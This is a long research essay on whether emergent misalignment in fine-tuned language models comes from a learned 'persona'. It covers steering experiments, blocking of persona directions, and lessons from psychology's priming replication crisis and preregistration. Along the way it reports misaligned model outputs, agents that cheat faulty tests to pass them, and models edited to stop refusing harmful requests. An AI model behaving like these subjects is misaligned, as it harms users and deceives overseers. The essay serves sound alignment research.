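| Numbers carry a preference | 78%, against 0.06% in the control | One particular preference | Several, but with large differences between models and traits |
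| Swearing evokes a coarse character | 10 of the 75 worst answers malicious, none in the control | A character described afterwards | None known |
| Trait training improves character | 9.1 points on average over 53 evaluations | Many kinds of good behaviour | None known |

A small rise in bad answers is weak evidence for a persona, because other explanations also predict it, such as fine-tuning disturbing the model in some general way. Gupta's team got misalignment rates of around 5% from harmless data, and Golechha's models gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions only 2 to 4% of the time. General disturbance doesn't predict that a model trained on numbers from another model will pick up that model's favorite animal, such as wolves or pandas. The researcher also names the animal before training, which leaves little room to reinterpret the result.

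Subliminal learning therefore has the best evidence that the effect is real, but the trait is usually too narrow to reveal much about character. The biographical experiments come much closer to showing a persona, since a model that takes on a historical figure's identity should also adopt his opinions and place itself in his period. But they lack an independent repeat of the fine-tuning, with enough runs to explain the spread from zero to 90%.

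Broad claims can also yield sharper predictions. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that a curve fitted to each pair of subjects can often predict how frequently a persona appears outside the training subject from how frequently it appears inside it. A new training run can prove such a prediction wrong.

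## Evidence that a persona inside the model is the cause

Priming researchers had a detailed theory of how a word puzzle could change the way someone walks. The last step, from thinking of slowness to moving slowly, relied on William James's nineteenth-century idea that thinking of an action makes a person more likely to perform it. But psychologists could not test this theory by switching off the stereotype in a student's mind and seeing whether the student sped up again.

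The theory also fit almost any outcome. When Dijksterhuis's students walked faster, for example, he explained it as a contrast with the stereotype. A theory that fits both slower and faster walking offers little protection against a false finding. Evidence that priming brought the stereotype to mind also did not show that it changed behavior, since Doyen's students apparently thought of old age but walked no more slowly.

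Researchers can look for a pattern in a language model's activations that seems to represent a persona, then strengthen, weaken or block it, which is an experiment psychologists could not run. Measuring the pattern is not enough, since Rao and colleagues found internal signatures that did not track behaviour. An intervention is better evidence, but its value depends on which part of the explanation it tests.

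### How OpenAI found a "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. If h is the model's activation at some point in a text, the autoencoder rewrites it as

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. Almost all the a's are zero at any one point, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it. Wang's team trained their autoencoder, which had 2.1 million features, on text from GPT-4o's original training. Their search had four steps.

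1. They put 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the average activity of each feature changed.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen across nine misaligned models and picked 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate, adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
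4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most strongly and gave the features names.

The feature that ranked tenth in step 2 had the strongest effect. It responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Its activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones the team examined, even on a single question.

Wang's team kept ten of 1,000 features because they changed the misalignment score, and this selection probably made the measured effects of those ten somewhat too large. The effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because subtracting the same features from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

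Vetter and colleagues ran a similar search in four open models. They chose about 30 features per model to steer with, mostly ones with labels that suggested jailbreaking, manipulation or mockery, and a fifth of these produced misalignment. As a control, they steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. The highest misalignment rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

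| Model | Label of the strongest feature | Misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive Gender Morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Each steering rate is the best result from about 30 features tested at several strengths, all scored on Betley's eight questions, so the table slightly overstates the effect of steering. Even so, 62% is too high to be noise.

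### What steering leaves open

Wang's measurements show that fine-tuning raises the activity of the toxic persona feature, and the steering experiments show that raising its activity can produce misaligned answers. Together, these results don't establish that fine-tuning produces misaligned answers by raising that feature. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature by one unit and gives a misalignment rate of 20%, while steering the feature gives 2% at one unit and 50% at eight. The feature may then account for only about 2 of the 20 percentage points, and some other change would have to explain the rest.

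Subtraction has a similar weakness, because a treatment can remove an effect without reversing its cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. When Vetter's team amplified a Gemma 2 feature labelled "polite uncertainty markers", the misalignment rate after medical fine-tuning fell from 27.5% to 1.25%, but few people would conclude that bad medical advice had misaligned the model by making it less polite.

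Two more of Vetter's results suggest caution. The features that fine-tuning raised most were not the ones that worked best for steering. And in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably correct misaligned models.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a clearer example of this gap. They used the method from Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, which identifies patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. With it, they built a persona direction from the ordinary chat version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without using any misaligned fine-tune. Adding this direction to the chat model raised its misalignment rate to 11.5%. But removing it from a model that had been misaligned by training on bad medical advice did not lower that model's rate, which was 27.3%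 after the removal. Removing a direction taken from that model's own misaligned answers instead resulted in a rate of 10.1%.

A direction can cause misalignment even when a particular fine-tune does not seem to rely on it. The comparison is imperfect because the Anthropic-style direction was removed at the model's last layer, which may have been too late to matter. Removing the model's own direction reduced the rate of misalignment by only about half, while removing a random direction made no difference.

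### Blocking the persona during training

A stronger test is to block the supposed route during training and see whether the model still becomes misaligned. Nadaf did this in Qwen2.5-14B. He chose which directions to block before he trained any misaligned model, so he could not have picked them for their effect on the result.

To find them, he had the ordinary model read the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description. For each of four subjects, including code and medicine, he took the four main directions of difference. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would, and most of what they shared lay outside the directions he found for writing style.

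Blocking these persona directions cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, across three seeds and 2,100 answers, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona directions to the untouched model, and as the amount increased, the misalignment rate rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%. At least 98% of answers remained coherent, and adding a random vector of the same size produced no misalignment.

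No other persona study has such a complete pair of interventions, but blocking also reduced the score for the bad advice the model was trained to give from 0.902 to zero. If blocking kept the model from learning that advice, there was nothing to spread to other subjects. Similarly, if students couldn't see the words in Bargh's puzzle, their walking at normal speed would not be evidence about the effect of stereotypes.

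Nadaf's data can't settle whether a persona inside the model is the cause, because he scored the trained behaviour on the same alignment scale as everything else, so any general improvement in the answers also lowers that score. He also did not test whether the blocked model could still portray a bad character on request. That test would have shown whether he had removed a misaligned persona or the model's ability to represent any bad character.

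His random control is also imperfect because it matched the number of blocked directions but not how much of the model's normal activity they carry. Blocking the persona directions may therefore have disturbed the model more than blocking random ones. However, the average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, which would be unexpected from simple damage.

The effect of blocking also depended on timing. Blocking the same directions in a model that was already misaligned removed only about 36% of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%). Either most of the behaviour depends on other directions or mechanisms once it has formed, or blocking works less well at that stage. In a further test, Nadaf left the activations alone and instead stopped the weights from changing along the persona directions. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction, so training can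 evoke the persona without changing the weights along those directions. All these results come from one model of one size, trained with LoRA.

### When pushing away from the persona backfires

Drake and Eberstadt tried a method that sounds almost the same as Nadaf's blocking and got the opposite result. They trained Qwen models on bad medical advice, this time updating all the weights, and steered the models away from the persona direction throughout training.

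| Model | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The result was first reported for the smaller model, a rise from 24% to 51% with one seed per condition. It held up when the experiment was repeated with three seeds at each model size, a check that most findings in this field have not passed.

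Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose a model has to move 5 units along the persona direction to fit the harmful answers. If the researchers subtract 4 units at every step, training has to supply 9. Once they stop subtracting, the model is left with all 9. Nadaf's blocking removes any movement along the direction, so training cannot compensate. On this reading, both experiments support the idea that the persona direction is involved in learning bad advice, since steering along a random direction had no such effect. The explanation came after the result, but it can be tested. If it is right, models that were steered away should end up further along the persona direction than ordinary misaligned models.

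Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model towards the persona while training all its weights on insecure code. The misalignment rate stayed at 0.5%, and they conclude that steering along this direction cannot install the behaviour. The compensation argument makes this null result less informative. If steering already shifts the model towards the persona, training puts less pressure on the weights to learn that shift. Anthropic's researchers have used this method to keep models from acquiring a trait.

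The training method made a difference even without steering. On insecure code, LoRA gave the 32-billion-parameter chat model a misalignment rate of 3.4%, while training all the weights gave 0.3%. Full training stayed below 1% with all five seeds, and LoRA produced the effect with four of the five. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small set of added weights can't easily learn insecure coding from scratch, so it is easier to reuse a malicious character that the model already represents. Full training, on their account, can learn a narrower solution. Bad medical advice produced rates above 20% with either method. They attribute this to the medical data being closer to general misbehaviour, but they have no good direct measure of that closeness. They have also hardly tested the contrast outside one family of models.

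### One character, several, or a breakdown

Calling the cause "a persona" suggests that different harmful datasets lead to the same character. Drake and Eberstadt extracted directions from models misaligned by insecure code and by each of three kinds of bad advice, then measured how similar the directions were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 unrelated. Insecure code and bad medical advice scored 0.27, and the other five pairs scored 0.03 to 0.12. Repeating the code fine-tune with new seeds gave directions that scored 0.75 to 0.84 against each other, so chance differences between runs don't explain the low scores.

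Li and colleagues likewise found no general misalignment direction that transferred between misaligned models. Nadaf, by contrast, found that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.90 on his own index, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this. The correction lowered the similarity between finance and sport from 0.57 to 0.04. Either figure is defensible, just as either rule for a judge's score of exactly 30 is.

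In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente question whether the fine-tuned model still has distinct characters to choose from. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. The characters' judgements became cruder after fine-tuning, with 0 or 5 making up 19% of GPT-4o's ratings before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

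The controls make this harder to interpret. Across four model families, consistency when the same character answered the same question again fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind. The evidence from inside the models is weaker. At the final layer of one Qwen model, the number of dimensions along which 1,000 characters varied fell by about 7 percentage points more after insecure code than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was half a point. Each condition had only one training run.

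Another of their comparisons fits less well with the idea that the model simply switches to a villain. Ordinary models rated care and fairness lower when they played toxic characters, but most models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. These models may not have become such a character, although a dishonest character might also claim to value fairness.

Costa and Vicente accept that a model could both shift to a darker character and lose some of its ability to keep characters apart. They propose training a model on harmful data while rewarding it for keeping its original in-character answers. If the model still became misaligned, that loss would not be necessary to explain emergent misalignment.

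### The persona selection model and its rivals

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of the persona explanation. According to the paper, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

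If a persona is the cause, fine-tuning on insecure code should make the Assistant more malicious in general, because someone who slips security holes into code is more likely than most people to be malicious. It should not have this effect when the user asked for the insecure code, since writing it is then no evidence of anything bad about the author. Drake and Eberstadt's results fit this prediction. When they presented the same code as a requested security exercise, misalignment in the chat model fell from about 5% to 0 of 800 answers with each of three seeds.

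Wang's team at OpenAI trained some models on subtly wrong advice and others on cartoonishly wrong advice. The second group gave more absurd or satirical answers, as one might expect if cartoonish errors suggest a joking persona.

Taken literally as a rule of inference, however, the model predicts too much. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of a malicious author after training = odds before × how much likelier a malicious author is to write the data

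If each example were only 1% likelier to come from a malicious author than from an honest one, 6,000 independent examples would multiply the odds by about 10²⁶. GPT-4o should have become consistently malicious, but it gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the broader set of questions. Perhaps a careless or only occasionally malicious author better explains the data, or perhaps fine-tuning is a poor approximation to inference about the author. The difference in results between LoRA and full training raises the same doubt about fine-tuning, since the insecure code is the same evidence about its author whichever weights the researchers train.

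Marks and colleagues present their account as a useful mental model and say they are unsure how complete it is. Like the theory of automatic activation, it can easily be made to fit opposing results. They count human-like behaviour by an assistant as evidence for the account. When an assistant makes an inhuman mistake, such as judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, they suggest that the model was trying to portray a human-like character but lacked the ability. They also note that features carried over from early training may be easier to interpret than features learned later. If so, researchers looking for familiar characters would find them disproportionately often.

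Several rival accounts explain the harm without a change in the model's character. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues argue that training settles on a broadly harmful solution because it is more stable and fits the training data better than a narrow one. Li's team attribute the harm to how closely a question resembles the training data.

An experiment could separate these accounts. Researchers would write one set of wrong answers about car repair and fine-tune two models on it, presenting the answers to one model as the work of an honest but confused mechanic and to the other as the work of a mechanic who wants customers to crash. They would then ask both models about subjects far from car repair and ask them to play a kind nurse. The table gives the result that the simplest version of each account implies.

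| Account | Confused and malicious versions compared | Playing a kind nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | One model makes mistakes, the other is malicious | Both models succeed |
| Broad harm is easier to learn | Similar amounts of harm | No clear prediction |
| Closeness to the training data | Similar harm at equal distance | Depends on how close the nurse's questions are |
| Persona-model collapse | Similar loss of distinct characters | The nurse becomes extreme or inconsistent |

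Existing comparisons of insecure code with its teaching version come close to the first half of this test, but their results differed between GPT-4o and Nadaf's smaller model. The mechanics would add a check on the *kind* of misbehaviour, which a single misalignment rate does not show.

### Naming what researchers find

People and a language model named a feature "toxic persona" after reading the texts that activate it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how badly this kind of interpretation can mislead an entire field. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people thought she had invented a phrase, but she might have signed for the water and then for the bird.

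Herb Terrace at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day act as an interpreter in the jungle. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted every sign. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues criticized claims that AI systems scheme against their developers, but their criticisms also apply to claims about personas. They object to striking anecdotes, missing controls and mental vocabulary that the results don't justify, and above all to studies that never state what a more mundane explanation would predict. The steering experiments answer the objection about controls, since steering in random directions had almost no effect. Wang's team also followed Terrace's example by looking beyond their best anecdote, a reasoning model that wrote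 of having a "bad boy" persona. They counted such remarks and found that models rewarded for wrong advice made them more often than models rewarded for right advice. However, what a model writes in its reasoning may not describe the process that produces its answer.

A simpler explanation for the steering results is that a feature represents harmful content rather than a harmful character. Adding such a feature would also produce harmful answers, so a misalignment rate can't distinguish the two. Vetter's strongest Gemma 2 features, for example, could represent different characters or just different topics. On the same question, one produced boasts about a world united in worship of the speaker, another produced moral rules for men and women, and a third produced rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

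Unlike a topic, a character has tastes, habits of speech and opinions about harmless things. If a feature represents a character, adding it should change how the model talks about breakfast or music, and raters who don't know which feature was added should be able to tell that the answers come from the same character. Woodruff observed that misaligned models tend to like unpopular art and music, which may be a change of this kind. But those models were fine-tuned, not altered by adding a feature, and a preference for bad music could have come from a general habit of giving bad answers.

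## What preregistration fixed and what it can do for fine-tuning studies

If a model talks differently about breakfast or music after a researcher adds a feature to it, almost any set of answers will suggest some character. The test is much more convincing if the researcher wrote down beforehand how that character should talk. Psychologists had the same problem with priming, and in the 2010s many of them began to commit to their predictions in advance by preregistering their studies or submitting them as registered reports.

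### How the two remedies work

A preregistration usually states a study's hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical tests. It is public and dated, so readers can compare the article with it. If the Beatles experiment had been preregistered, readers would have noticed that the article left out the third song. Preregistration also keeps the data from influencing the choice of analysis, so the test keeps its nominal 5% false-positive rate.

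Preregistration therefore addresses flexible analysis but does much less about unpublished null results, because a researcher can register a study, find nothing and never write it up. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, about two thirds of the published trials would be positive.

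A registered report removes the journal's reason to prefer positive results. The authors submit their introduction, method and analysis plan before collecting data, while reviewers can still ask for changes to the design. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results, provided the authors carry out the study as agreed. The 40-laboratory replication of professor priming was a registered report.

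### Whether registration changes the results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

Some of that gap may arise because registered reports, like the preregistered priming studies, often retest findings that researchers already doubt. But a 96% success rate is still hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed about 96% power to reach it, and psychology experiments usually have far less.

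The evidence that preregistration helps is weaker when a journal hasn't committed in advance to publishing the study. One team matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 others on similar topics and found almost the same share of positive results in both groups. The preregistered studies had larger samples, however, with a median of 216 people compared with 116.

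| Field and type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, others |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, preregistered, matched by topic | 69% | 68% |
| Links between brain measures and psychology, preregistered | 81% | 97% |
| Parapsychology, preregistered | 16% | 47% |

The brain figures come from *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, which found only 26 preregistered studies among 515. The parapsychology figures come from Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, and are useful because most scientists believe the effects in that field do not exist. If those scientists are right, about 5% of single tests should be significant. The preregistered studies' rate of 16% is still too high, but it is much closer to 5% than the other studies' rate. Journals rejecting null results may explain part of the difference, since all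 the comparison studies came from journals.

*Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the mixed record. The study examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration by itself made no detectable difference to the signs of p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Trials registered with a detailed analysis plan showed fewer of those signs, but many registrations had no such plan, or one too vague to rule anything out.

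### What a plan cannot do

Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal. Two followed their plan completely, one disclosed every departure, and nine disclosed none. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports that more than two thirds of preregistered studies contained a hypothesis missing from the registration.

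Departing from a preregistered plan can improve a study. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out that strictly following a faulty plan can produce invalid statistics. It is sensible to report the planned analysis alongside the better one and explain the change.

Even a perfect plan leaves researchers free to choose what to study. Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that they can pick a design because it is likely to contradict earlier work, then preregister it, a practice he calls "pre-hacking". Researchers would report each analysis honestly, but the literature would still be full of conflicting results that depend on small differences in design.

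Preregistration cannot fix a bad measure either. If a persona team had preregistered the automatic judge in Yin's study, it would have committed to using a judge that makes errors. Preregistration also would not have revealed that Rao's safe answers were longer than the risky ones.

### Why a date proves less when the subject is a model

If a psychologist secretly tests 30 students, gets a lucky result and then preregisters the same experiment, the registered study still needs 30 new students, and the earlier luck does not carry over to them. A persona researcher who does the same may be able to repeat the lucky result by reusing the random seed. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of how models retain what they read in training, found that runs with the same seed reached identical weights on two different machines.

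Suppose a dataset has no effect on a model's character, and comparing one treated run with one control run gives a false positive 5% of the time. A researcher who privately tries 14 seeds has a 51% chance of at least one false positive. If the researcher then preregisters a seed that gave a false positive and runs it again, the result will almost certainly repeat. A new seed would have only a 5% chance of giving a false positive.

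New seeds do not help if the researcher has used private runs to choose the questions or the dataset. If someone tries 20 datasets, finds one that misaligns the model and registers only that one, the result may still replicate. It would be a true finding about that dataset, but readers who don't know that the other 19 did not misalign the model could easily take it as evidence about narrow bad data in general.

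*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration form for this problem. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and the rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. If a language model scores the results, they would also fix its version and instructions. They would state how many prompts and models they had already tried, and confirm that they had not begun collecting data for the registered test. A team that plans to check its result on several models would list them all beforehand and report the results for all of them.

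To show how much freedom researchers have, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring and others a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as evidence that the effect was robust.

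The economist John Horton and his colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Publishing the code lets others repeat the reported version but doesn't reveal the versions that failed, so it can't replace preregistration.

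Fine-tuning falls between the two cases. Each run is expensive enough that few teams could search thousands of fine-tunes. But once a model is trained, trying another question or scoring rule costs almost nothing.

Vaccaro's form relies on researchers to describe their own private work, which is its weak point. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can lie, and honest ones may forget what they tried months earlier. Persona researchers could offer something easier to check, such as a full list of the fine-tuning jobs on their account. They could also take their random seeds from a public lottery drawn after they file the plan, and ask another team to write new test questions.

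### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a way to rule out private piloting. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule defining which future models are eligible. When a company releases the first eligible model, they run the registered test on it. Nobody outside that company could have tried the procedure on the model before the plan was registered.

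Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which the right answer was "no effect". In one, models judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, all of which the team assumed were human-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories, though neither day was reliably lower. The team tried 11 ways of asking, some deliberately slanted, on 20 models. They counted a "hack" whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

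A way of asking that produced a hack in one model usually failed in the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues preregistered the procedure before six of the models came out. Of the seven hacks that worked on the last model before the registration, six failed on the first eligible model after it.

The diary figure is weak evidence. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a model that guessed at random would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. In the team's full results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and wording (24%) reached 53%. Wordings that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than other wordings did. Most of these hacks were probably luck, and any fresh test would have shown this.

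The reviews are a better test of deliberate slanting. About 12% of all combinations passed the 3% line, but among those that had worked on the previous model, 26% did, so part of the bias seems to carry over to new models. Waiting for a new model without preregistering would not have been enough either, because four of the six later models could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 wordings.

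### Whether the next model would settle a persona claim

A fine-tuning team could apply the protocol by fixing its dataset, control, questions and judge, then training the first suitable model released afterwards. This would rule out a lucky seed as the explanation and test whether the finding extends beyond the model in which the team discovered it.

A failure would be hard to interpret, though. Thomas and colleagues checked that their protocol keeps real effects by creating food diaries in which the second day was lower in calories. The next model detected the difference about as often as the same model did in a second test. But any competent model could find that difference, because it was in the diaries. The effect of a fine-tune depends on the model itself, so it can be real in one model and absent from the next.

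Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned every open model Schreiber and Goldstein tried, so a team that preregistered a test of it on the next model could be fairly confident of success. Their results also suggest that a team that had found the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o would probably fail to find it in the next open model, even though the effect in GPT-4o is real. The team could then blame the new model's size or training.

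A team could avoid that argument by registering two tests with separate conclusions. The first would use new runs of the original model to test whether the effect exists there, and the second would test whether it generalises to the next model. The team would also state in advance how many new models would have to show the effect before it claimed that the effect holds for language models in general.

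The plan also faces practical obstacles. The median wait for a new model in Thomas's study was about ten days, but that counts chat models from four companies, and outsiders cannot fine-tune most of them. The wait for an open model small enough for the team to afford to train could be much longer. A learning rate that suits one model may barely change another or may ruin it, so the plan needs a rule for choosing the rate. The team could choose a rate that brings the model to a stated level on the narrow task, without looking at its answers to unrelated questions.

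The training data of a model trained after 2025 may also include Betley's questions and datasets, which are public, along with descriptions of what a misaligned model is supposed to say. That would make the newest model a worse subject than an older one, at least for the original questions.

Holding back part of the evidence is often more practical than waiting. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, named three replication seeds before training any model with them. It then trained those models but left them unexamined so that they could be used to test predictions registered in advance. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, held back part of its data. It explored one part, wrote down 13 predictions with limits on the size of each result, and scored the remaining part once. Nine predictions held as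 specified. Readers have to trust that nobody looked at the held-back evidence early, but the four misses suggest that the test was genuine.

Neither method deals with failures that nobody publishes. In persona research, some null results appear only on personal blogs, and there is no record of how many datasets have failed to misalign a model. Registered reports would help, if journals and conferences offered them for this work. The delay would be a serious problem, because a company can withdraw a model from fine-tuning while reviewers are still reading the plan. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4.1 models used to study subliminal learning from fine-tuning.

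### Recent plans and what became of them

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that a single researcher can preregister many experiments in detail. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, which were language models using tools to work on programming problems. Each problem contained a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome, analysis code, and a predicted range for each result. A result could therefore be in the predicted direction but still fall outside the predicted range.

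Running experiments in sequence let Vaid turn an explanation for a surprising result into a prediction that the next experiment could refute. In an early experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid suspected the cause was a sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and preregistered another experiment to check. In that experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when given the sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

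Vaid also discloses several changes. The program that flagged cheating was right only 78% of the time in the first experiment, so Vaid revised it, and Vaid wrote the plan for combining all the experiments after they had finished. But outsiders cannot yet check the plans, because Vaid stored them in the project's own repository and promises to release them on publication. The number of agents also overstates the variety of the evidence. About 80% of the agents were sessions of one model, and most conditions used 14 problems, each repeated six times. These experiments involved no fine-tuning, but even careful preregistration would not remove the same limitation from a persona study with eight questions.

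Private records of this kind are common. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second its plan became final but acknowledges that only a private repository recorded the time. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) used software that would not run if anyone had altered the plan, but its author declines to call this preregistration because no public registry held a copy. That seems right, because a lock on the researcher's own computer prevents accidental changes, but readers still have to trust the researcher about the date.

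Preregistering a plan does not guarantee that a team follows it. The publicly registered plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information, excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores in one part of the analysis came from a pilot. Readers can easily discover this because the paper sets out each registered analysis beside the one the researchers ran.

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open models with versions that another developer had edited to stop them refusing requests. He predicted in his plan that the unedited models would give a confidence of 0.45 or less in their decisions more often than the edited ones. Hardly any model ever gave such a low figure, so he had to report the prediction as unconfirmed. He then tried a limit of 0.60, which he labelled as exploratory, and found that one pair of models differed in the opposite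 direction to his prediction.

Fafuła had also promised to finalize a list of words expressing doubt before the experiment, but did so only afterwards. He therefore downgraded that test to exploratory and reported results for other versions of the list. When he found that a faulty template had garbled one model's instructions, he discarded the whole run and collected the data again. Without the plan, readers could not have known that 0.60 was the second limit he tried.

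*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the closest parallel to a persona study, tried to teach a small Gemma model to state how sure it was of its answers. The preregistered plan fixed the LoRA settings and included a control model trained on the same confidence figures in shuffled order. The preregistered fine-tune failed. The researchers traced this to a filter that had removed the 893 of 2,000 training items on which the model's usual answer was wrong, leaving too little variety in the confidence figures. They put the items back, trained again, and described the improved result as a rescue that they had not preregistered. The next step would be to preregister the new recipe and run it with untried seeds.

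## Standards of evidence for persona claims

Preregistration commits a team to a standard of evidence, but the team still has to choose that standard. Psychology's rules need some adjustment for language models, because models differ from student participants in ways that make some of the failures seen in priming research less likely and others more likely.

### Where the comparison with priming breaks down

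Fine-tuning is a much stronger treatment than a word puzzle. The students in Bargh's study unscrambled 30 sentences, while Betley's team adjusted a model's weights on about 6,000 examples. That much training can be expected to change a model a lot, but it is surprising how far the change spreads beyond the training subject.

Researchers can also train one copy of a model on harmful data and another on harmless data, knowing that the two copies were identical beforehand. Psychologists have to put different people in each group and hope that the differences average out. If a team publishes its trained weights, a sceptic can test the same model with new questions. To repeat Bargh's priming experiment, Doyen had to recruit new students in another country, so Bargh could attribute the failed replication to the change of country.

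Ten training runs of GPT-4o start from copies of the same model, so they are more like ten treatments of one person than treatments of ten people, and they provide little evidence about other models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on the same thirteen datasets. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible result, the average shift towards bad behaviour ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another. Eight models is a small sample for a claim about language models in general, because each model counts as one participant.

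Psychologists can also measure time directly with a stopwatch, while persona researchers need a judge to interpret a model's answers. If a company withdraws a model, persona researchers can no longer test it, whereas psychologists can always recruit more students.

Small samples are less of a threat to the best-known persona effects than they were to priming, because those effects are large and the controls are close to zero. They are still a serious threat to comparisons between datasets or remedies. Inferring a hidden cause from a measured behaviour is as risky as it was in priming research in 1996, and unpublished failures can distort both literatures in the same way.

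### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues classify evidence by the claims it supports. Behavioural evidence, such as Betley's 20% figure, supports claims of the form "in setting S, according to evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p".

Functional evidence shows that the behaviour causes harm in a setting where people might really use the model, and that the harm persists when the users and wording change. If the harm is to people, researchers usually have to study people rather than rely on a judge. Betley's eight questions can't provide this evidence because nobody acts on the answers.

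Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens. It requires intervening on the proposed cause and testing other explanations. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a 2024 study that found a direction that controls refusal in several open models. When the researchers removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests but kept nearly all of their general ability.

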